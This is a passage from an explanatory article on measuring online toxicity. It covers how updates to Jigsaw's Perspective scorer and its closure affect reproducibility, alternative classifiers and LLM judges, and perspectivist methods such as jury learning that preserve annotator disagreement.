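The 12-place jump came from a fall of only 1.7 percentage points, from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had nearly equal results, so their order meant little even before the rescoring. The least toxic models, most of them from the company Cohere, stayed near the top. Pozzobon and colleagues worked at Cohere and its research lab, but they used outputs that HELM had published, so others could repeat the check.

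HELM's figures were not comparable with those in other papers anyway. It used fewer continuations, and it counted identical toxic continuations only once but still divided by five. A model that wrote the same insult five times would get a toxic fraction of 20% instead of 100%.

Updates also affected research on detoxification, which means making models write less toxic text. UDDIA, a method that adjusts a model's choice of words as it writes, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs a few months later, they got 23.6% and found no announcement explaining the difference.

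The UDDIA paper copied the results of competing methods from a 2021 paper, so an older version of Perspective had scored those methods. When a single version scored everything, UDDIA did worse relative to the others on expected maximum toxicity than in the published comparison, while its relative position on the other two metrics hardly changed. A new detoxification method can therefore gain an advantage simply because Perspective scored it later.

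### Mixing old and new scores

Researchers can make a similar mistake within a single study. They often score their model's continuations with the current version of the tool but use the prompts' published scores to decide which prompts count as toxic. The "toxic" group then includes thousands of prompts that score as harmless on the current version. These milder prompts tend to get milder continuations, which lower the group's average toxicity and make the model look safer.

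The published toxic fraction for text-curie-001 on toxic prompts was 10.7%. Rescoring the same continuations lowered it to 9.0%, but rescoring the prompts as well raised it to 12.8%. Rescoring the prompts also raised the model's toxic fraction on non-toxic prompts, from 1.7% to 2.1%. Both fractions can rise at once because the prompts that move from the toxic group to the non-toxic group are milder than the remaining toxic prompts but more provocative than most non-toxic ones.

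Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs along with the scores and the date of scoring. Anyone comparing methods should rescore all the available outputs together, and assume that scores for unpublished outputs are out of date. People who maintain a benchmark should rescore a fixed set of texts each time they add a model. If those scores have changed, they should rescore every earlier model, and mark or remove the results of any they can't rescore. Pozzobon and colleagues also ask the companies that run scoring services to number their versions and announce updates consistently.

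### Do updates make the scores better?

Some updates clearly fixed mistakes, so the old scores aren't worth restoring for their own sake. The toxicity score for the start of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" (IoT means "internet of things") fell from 0.78 to 0.02.

Other changes are harder to judge. The score for a remark that somebody had made "assloads of animated shorts" rose from 0.14 to 0.60, though the remark insults nobody. Prompts that were no longer scored as toxic often contained the words "black", "white" or "sex". Jigsaw may have fixed a tendency to score those words too highly, or the model may now give low scores to prejudice in polite language. Pozzobon and colleagues looked at examples but had no human labels for the 10,000 prompts, so they could not say how many of the changes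 were corrections.

Even if every change was an improvement, Jigsaw could have kept the old versions available under fixed numbers. Researchers could then have used the better scores for new work and the older ones to check published results. Hartmann and colleagues cite EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a widely used program for testing language models, as a working example. Its contributors raise a test's version number whenever a change breaks comparison with earlier results. Keeping old models running costs money, but far less than redoing years of research. Freezing a single version would not work, because people keep inventing new slurs and coded insults.

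### What the closure takes away

Rescoring will be impossible once Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company will not help users migrate to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate service of this kind. It stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February.

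Hartmann and colleagues' count of 241 papers probably understates the amount of affected research. They could not obtain the full text of 57 papers, and their search missed 12 others that they found by tracing the origins of datasets.

Hartmann and colleagues also worry about circularity, because Perspective both filtered training data and scored the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly flags a friendly post in African American English, the filter removes it and the model learns less about how people use that dialect. Scoring the model with Perspective can't reveal this loss, because a model that avoids everything Perspective flags gets a good score.

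In a simple example from the RealToxicityPrompts paper, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on web documents that Perspective had rated non-toxic. The model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, also measured with Perspective, fell from 0.48 to 0.23. The model probably both became less toxic and learned to avoid the words that Perspective reacts to. Human ratings can help to separate these effects, and they were the main measure in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). How much circularity has distorted results overall is unknown, since Hartmann and colleagues argue from documented cases and have not measured it.

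To preserve a partial record of Perspective's scoring, Hartmann and colleagues sent it 77 public datasets between May and August 2026 and published the scores of 5.9 million texts. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and compare its scores with Perspective's. The archive contains only scores and record identifiers, so users must get the texts from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available.

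The archive can't score new text. A company that releases a language model in January 2027 won't be able to get Perspective scores for its outputs, so it can't compare them directly with earlier results. The archive also can't restore the version used in a 2020 paper. Perspective's version number isn't available, so the archive records when each text was scored but not which version scored it. Someone could train a new model to imitate the archived scores, but it would reproduce Perspective's errors and add new ones. Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to use the archive only for historical comparison, and have asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines.

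### What could replace Perspective?

The main alternatives differ in whether researchers can keep using the same version, who defines what they measure, and whether the user's instructions affect the score.

| Tool | Can researchers keep the same version? | Who sets the definition? | Do instructions affect the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Yes | Jigsaw, through the training data | No |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Only while OpenAI offers it | OpenAI | No |
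| Open-weight guard models | Yes | Mostly whoever writes the instructions | Yes |
| Language models as judges | Only if they can save the model | Whoever writes the instructions | Yes |

Detoxify is a free, open-source classifier. Researchers can save a numbered release, such as *detoxify 0.5.2*, and run it for as long as they like. But Unitary's *Detoxify endpoints* explains that its models learned from three competitions that Jigsaw ran, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Single words can also affect the scores strongly. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, its developers report that "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.7%. Using the same release makes results easier to compare, but it repeats such mistakes and doesn't make the scores more valid.

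OpenAI's moderation service, like Perspective, is free and controlled by the company that provides it. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* names a dated version from September 2024, so Hartmann and colleagues are slightly too harsh when they criticise the service for offering only a "latest" version that may change. Researchers still can't download the dated version, and a copy of OpenAI's guide warns that upgrades may force users to readjust rules based on the service's scores. Those scores express confidence that a text breaks OpenAI's policy in categories such as hate and violence. They don't measure toxicity in general, so researchers can't simply use them to continue a series of Perspective scores.

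Researchers can save the exact version of a guard model such as Llama Guard, because its weights (the numbers learned in training) are public. They must also save the definition they wrote into the instructions, because different wording can produce a different score. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier both is reproducible and has a properly stated construct. A careful team could come close to meeting both conditions by publishing the model version, the full instructions and the threshold, but it would still need to show that the scores match what the instructions describe.

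### How well do language models judge toxicity?

Researchers increasingly use general-purpose language models to rate texts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter*, tested 120 setups, combining ten models, four rating scales and three levels of detail in the instructions. The models rated 521 sentences that another language model had written. Fifteen people had rated each sentence for toxicity from 1 to 7.

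The judges' average ratings typically differed from the human average by 0.16 points. Perspective's scores were 0.82 points too low and Detoxify's were 1.03 too low. This comparison is a little unfair to the classifiers, because their 0-to-1 scores don't measure how toxic a text is, and the researchers stretched those scores onto the seven-point scale. The researchers also left out the most toxic sentences to protect the raters.

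The choice of scale alone could shift a judge's average by 0.93 points. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges tended to rate sentences as too toxic, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the scale. More detailed instructions reduced the problem. The choice of model also mattered, but no model was consistently best. GLM-5.3 came first in four designs and ninth in two others. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the typical deviation from human ratings by 35%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a finding that fewer than 8% of language-generation studies with a model judge compare its ratings with people's, so most researchers who use one would not notice a bad design.

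For hate speech, model judges tend to flag more than people do. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge gave the same label as human annotators for 86.4% of 7,838 texts. It labelled 748 texts hateful that people had not, and missed 270 that people had. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found that all nine models they tested flagged comments more readily than the median human annotator, though the models ranked comments in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.916). A study that switches from Perspective to a model judge could therefore report more toxicity or hate even if nothing has changed online.

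The models' strictness also depended on the order of the questions and the group a comment was about. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by nearly half. All nine models were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than their general strictness would predict, and most were less likely to do so for comments about gay people. Such differences could distort a comparison between groups even if the model is accurate on average.

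A judge that matches the average person may match some people better than others. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 open-weight models with annotators who had rated texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They looked at the spread of each group's ratings, since two groups with the same average can disagree in different ways. Without any information about the annotator, the models matched white and college-educated annotators best. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, found that four small models diverged systematically from annotators in Sub-Saharan Africa. The larger of those models were also more confident when they chose a label that no human annotator had chosen.

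Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling a model whose view to take often made its ratings worse if it had been trained to follow instructions. Black annotators rated comments as slightly more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking a model to answer as a Black annotator raised its ratings by 0.080 and made them match Black annotators' actual ratings less closely. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet asking for a woman's view raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models' ratings seem to reflect a stereotype of who takes offence, and larger models did no better. Occhipinti and colleagues advise researchers who want a particular group's judgements to recruit annotators from that group.

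## Can toxicity be measured in a way that keeps context and disagreement?

Recruiting annotators from a particular group achieves little if their ratings are then combined with everyone else's into a single score. Suppose ten people rate a post's toxicity from 1 to 5. The seven outside the group that the post targets each give it 1, and the three in the group each give it 5. A majority vote would label the post harmless, and the mean rating would be 2.2, which no annotator gave.

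Perspectivism is the view that datasets and models should preserve disagreements between annotators instead of reducing them to one label. Researchers can do this in several ways, depending on which question they want to answer.

| Result reported | For this post | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless | What did most of these raters think? |
| Distribution | 70% gave 1, 30% gave 5 | How divided were they? |
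| Individual prediction | 1 or 5 | What would this particular person say? |
| Jury drawn half from each group | 3 | What if both groups counted equally? |
| Targeted group's mean | 5 | What do the people it targets think? |

### From raw labels to chosen juries

The simplest method is to publish every annotator's label. Other researchers can then combine the labels in their own way, which they can't do from the majority result alone. To calculate the targeted group's mean rating, they also need to know which annotators belong to that group.

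A model can also learn to predict the distribution of labels for new posts. For the example post, a good prediction would be 70% and 30%, which would show a moderator that people disagree. But as Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jury Learning*, a distribution shows how many people disagree but not who they are. The 70/30 split would look the same if the three dissenters were careless workers.

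In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained a model to predict each annotator's labels separately. The model combines a shared language model with a small output layer for each annotator, trained on the posts that person labelled. The main test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for hate speech by at least three of 18 annotators.

The majority vote of the 18 predictions matched the human majority with an F1 of 0.595, compared with 0.573 for a classifier trained on majority labels. The gain came from fewer false alarms, which raised precision from 0.50 to 0.59. Recall fell from 0.69 to 0.60, so a platform most concerned about missing hate speech might prefer the majority-label classifier. On a second dataset, about emotions, the new model did better for only two of six emotions.

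Disagreement among the predictions may be more useful than their majority vote. Davani and colleagues measure it by multiplying the share of "hateful" predictions by the share of "not hateful" ones, for a maximum of 0.25. A 30–70 split like the one in the example gives 0.21. On the Gab posts, disagreement averaged 0.049 when the model's majority label was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. A platform could therefore send contested posts to a human moderator.

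Jury learning lets the user choose whose predicted judgements count. Gordon and colleagues used a dataset by Kumar and colleagues (2021), in which 17,280 Americans rated 107,620 social media comments, usually five people to a comment. Like a film recommendation system, the model predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment, based on the comment's wording, the annotator's other ratings, and traits such as race, gender and politics. The user then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The program fills the seats at random with matching annotators, averages their predicted ratings, repeats this with other jurors and reports the median of these averages.

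The predictions for individual annotators were off by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same score for every annotator. Of the four racial groups reported, the standard classifier had the largest error for Black annotators, at 1.12. Individual predictions reduced that error to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues also asked online community moderators to design juries, and analysed 16 of those juries. Their share of non-white members was 2.9 times that of the original annotator pool, and on average they reversed 14% of the standard classifier's decisions. The reversals aren't necessarily improvements, and some may come from the change of model rather than from who was on the jury, because the comparison didn't include a jury that matched the original pool.

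In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) estimate how members of the group that a comment targets would rate it. They argue that these people bear the harm and usually have the most relevant experience. One model predicts which group the comment targets, and another predicts the ratings of annotators from that group. On the Kumar dataset, the error in predicting the group's average rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model without information about the annotators.

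However, the predicted target exactly matched a human's answer for only 58 of 100 comments. If the model picks the wrong target, it estimates the opinion of the wrong group. The 0.59 figure doesn't count such mistakes, because the researchers compared the model's estimates with ratings from members of whichever group it had picked.

### Do demographic traits predict a person's ratings?

A group's average can be a poor guide to its individual members, and assuming otherwise is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether annotators' demographic groups help predict their individual ratings. They used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 annotators from the Kumar dataset and extended Davani and colleagues' model with layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they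 shuffled the annotators into random groups of similar sizes. The model with real groups did not predict ratings significantly better than the one with random groups or the one without groups.

This is compatible with the jury learning results. Gordon and colleagues' model had an error of 0.81 when it used annotators' traits but not their individual identities, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier and 0.61 for the full model. Traits help a little when researchers know nothing else about a person, and add little once they have that person's past ratings.

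A larger test suggests that even the small benefit can be misleading. For *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on five datasets with 147,297 ratings of offensiveness, politeness and other subjective qualities. Adding an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved predictions somewhat, but adding the annotator's ID number improved them much more. Neither helped noticeably for annotators who were not in the training data. The benefit of traits came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of them, which identified each person much as an ID number would.

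Fleisig and colleagues' gains may come partly from the same source. In their data, more than 91% of the distinct combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to just one annotator each. They also split the data into training and test sets by comment, so most annotators in the test set had probably rated training comments too. Race was the most useful single demographic trait, but a model given only the text and the annotator's race did no better than one given the text alone.

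Two groups can still differ in their average toxicity ratings even when their members vary so much that group membership is a poor guide to any one person's ratings. The 2023 study also used comments on all kinds of subjects, and its authors expect annotators' traits to matter more when a text concerns the groups in question. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead clusters annotators by how closely their labels agree.

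### Scoring a system without one correct label

If no single label is correct, researchers can compare a system's predictions with the whole set of human judgements. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to do this in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, their report on the Learning With Disagreements competition.

One way is to compare distributions. For rating scales, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. Zero is a perfect match. For the example post, with 70% ones and 30% fives:

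- Predicting 1 for everyone gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, because 30% of the ratings must move four points.
- Predicting 2 for everyone gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6.
- Predicting 70% ones and 30% fours gives 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

The prediction closest to the mean does worst, since it describes nobody's opinion.

The other way is to compare predictions person by person. Suppose a system correctly predicts that ten raters will give seven ones and three fives, but assigns the fives to three people outside the targeted group instead of the three inside it who gave them. The system is wrong about six of the ten raters, even though its predicted distribution is perfect.

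Fifteen teams submitted predictions in 2025. In the person-by-person test on irony, the winning system was right about 71% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. The gains on sarcasm were larger. The winners found that giving their model examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped a lot, while demographics had a negligible effect. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed system, which used past labels in a similar way. Nationality and ethnicity did help another team, which used a smaller model.

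These results apply only indirectly to toxicity because the 2025 datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and logical inference. The 2023 competition had covered hate speech, misogyny and offensiveness. Every annotator in the 2025 tests also appeared in the training data, so they didn't test whether a system can predict the judgements of new annotators.

### Somebody still has to decide

A moderator has to either keep a post or remove it. Perspectivist methods postpone that decision, and in jury learning it depends openly on a value judgement about how many jurors should come from the targeted group. That number can't be determined from the ratings. Suppose a platform removes posts with an average rating of 3 or more. If six members of a twelve-person jury come from the targeted group, the example post averages 3 and is removed, but if five do, it averages 2.67 and stays up.

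Gordon and colleagues reply that majority voting involves the same kind of choice but leaves it unstated. The annotators behind their standard classifier amount to a jury that is 74% white, and users of such a classifier rarely know this. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective.

The reply is convincing against the view that majority voting is neutral, but it doesn't show that a chosen jury is better. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a user who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that platforms could use juries to avoid blame for their own decisions. Users can also try different juries on real comments until they get the decisions they want. Platforms could limit this by fixing the jury's composition in advance and publishing it. Researchers have an easier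 task because they can report both the majority's view and the targeted group's view.

### Does the conversation change the label?

Preserving every rating doesn't help if all the raters misunderstood the comment. "Great argument!" looks friendly on its own, but in one Wikipedia discussion it was a reply to a comment calling somebody "inherently stupid".

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) used that example in *Toxicity Detection* and measured how often context matters. Two groups of crowdworkers labelled the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The label changed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine became toxic with context and four became non-toxic. Each group supplied only three ratings per comment, so some labels might have differed even if both groups had seen the same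 context.

In a larger experiment, workers labelled 10,000 comments without context and 10,000 others with it. They judged 0.6% of the comments toxic without context and 1.5% with it. Context probably explains much of this gap, but the procedure may have contributed. In preliminary tests, workers tended to ignore long conversations, so the researchers showed only one earlier comment and asked how toxic the earlier comment was compared with the new one. That question could have made workers look harder for toxicity.

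Later studies also found that context changes people's judgements. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) reviews several, including one by Menini and colleagues, who had 8,000 tweets relabelled with and without the earlier messages in the thread.

Context has helped classifiers less consistently. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of giving them the previous comment and found no evidence that it helped. If context changes only 5% of labels, a classifier that ignores it can still get up to 95% right, so using context can raise scores on an ordinary test only slightly. A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), found that classifiers made larger errors on posts whose ratings depended more on context, and recommended training on more such posts. According to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*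 (2025), some later systems gained 2 to 6 percentage points in F1 from context such as earlier comments or article titles, but in other cases extra context made no difference or reduced performance.

In newer datasets, annotators see the surrounding conversation when they label a comment. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers label just under 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages, each shown in its thread. The annotators also recorded what a comment implied and about whom. When they seemed to disagree, they had often read the comment in different but defensible ways, which a label of only "toxic" or "not toxic" would have hidden.

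Even here, the context is limited. Annotators can't read dozens of comments for every label, so the researchers cut the threads into chains of about five. The dataset is supposed to cover toxic language in general, but they selected threads by using GPT-4o to check comments for hate speech, so it may contain too few comments that are merely rude.

### Toxicity as an event

In *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) argue that a text has no toxicity of its own for context to reveal. Their Contextual Stress Framework assigns toxicity to an event, which consists of a message, its context and an audience. The audience can be one person or a group. Two quantities between 0 and 1 describe the event:

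- ν (nu) is how strongly the audience perceives the message as violating relevant norms.
- σ (sigma) is how much stress the audience feels because of how it interprets the message.

A function combines distress and norm violation into a toxicity score. The score must be zero if either quantity is zero, and it must never fall when either one rises. Multiplying the two meets these conditions, and so does taking the smaller of the two. A crude joke that upsets nobody therefore scores zero, as does distressing news that violates no norm.

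Berezin and colleagues suggest scoring a whole audience with a weighted average, though choosing the weights is as much a value judgement as choosing a jury. Suppose the example post has ν = 0.9 and σ = 0.8 for each of the three people in the targeted group, and causes the other seven no stress. Multiplying ν by σ gives 0.72 for each of the three and zero for everyone else. With equal weights, the post scores 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.22. If the targeted group gets half the total weight, it scores 0.36.

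The position paper includes no experiment showing that these scores track harm better than existing ones. The psychological research it cites supports a narrower claim, that social threats can cause measurable stress. The framework also leaves much open, including how to combine ν and σ. If both are 0.5, multiplying them gives 0.25 and taking the smaller number gives 0.5, so two studies could both follow the framework and report very different scores. The paper proposes tests, such as checking whether a system's score changes when the same words appear in a different context, but does not run them.

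Stress is also hard to attribute to a particular message. A reader's heart rate may rise because of the message, the rest of the argument or something offline, and angry replies can come from an organised campaign. An experiment could randomly show people either an insult or a neutral message and compare their average stress, but it wouldn't show how much stress a particular post caused a particular reader. People who receive constant abuse might also react less to each new insult, which would make the abuse look milder. Berezin and colleagues acknowledge the attribution problem and say that missing evidence should count as uncertainty, not as evidence of no stress.

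The opposite problem arises when people are upset by something harmless. Someone who believes that gay relationships are immoral may feel real stress at a couple's wedding photo. For that viewer, both quantities could be high. The framework requires researchers to state which norms and audiences they consider relevant, so they can exclude this case, but they can't use the stress measurement to justify doing so.

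Berezin and colleagues discuss a profane, hostile message in Chinese sent to somebody who can't read the language. Their framework rates it low in toxicity because the recipient perceives no violation and feels no stress. This is reasonable for a measure of harm that has already happened, but it is a poor guide for a moderator, since the recipient may translate the message later and other people may already be able to read it. Coded insults raise a similar problem. If the targets miss the meaning and the sender's allies enjoy it, nobody feels stress, but the message can still spread contempt. Berezin and colleagues allow the audience to include expected readers, which helps with the Chinese message. A platform would still need a separate measure of hostility to deal with threats and insults that haven't yet reached anyone who understands them.

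### The privacy cost

Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to accept whatever context its definition of toxicity depends on. For a definition like that of Berezin and colleagues, this context could include the speaker's identity, the relationship between speaker and target, and signs of the reader's emotional state. A platform that collected all this to protect people from abuse would also have a detailed record of their private lives. Berezin and colleagues warn that others could misuse their framework to justify intrusive surveillance, and advise collecting as little personal data as possible.

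Annotators face risks too, because researchers may need to know their sexual orientation, religion or politics to put them on the right jury. Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers could link such records to other data. The unusual combinations of traits that helped Orlikowski and colleagues' model recognise individuals could also help an attacker identify them. In a country that persecutes a group, its members may not be able to identify themselves safely.

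Answers to less intrusive questions can replace some of this information. Fleisig and colleagues found that a model given only annotators' race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem predicted ratings about as well as one given their full demographic information. But researchers can't calculate a targeted group's average without knowing who belongs to it, and with few raters even an average can expose individuals. In the example, publishing the group's mean of 5 out of 5 reveals that all three members gave a 5.
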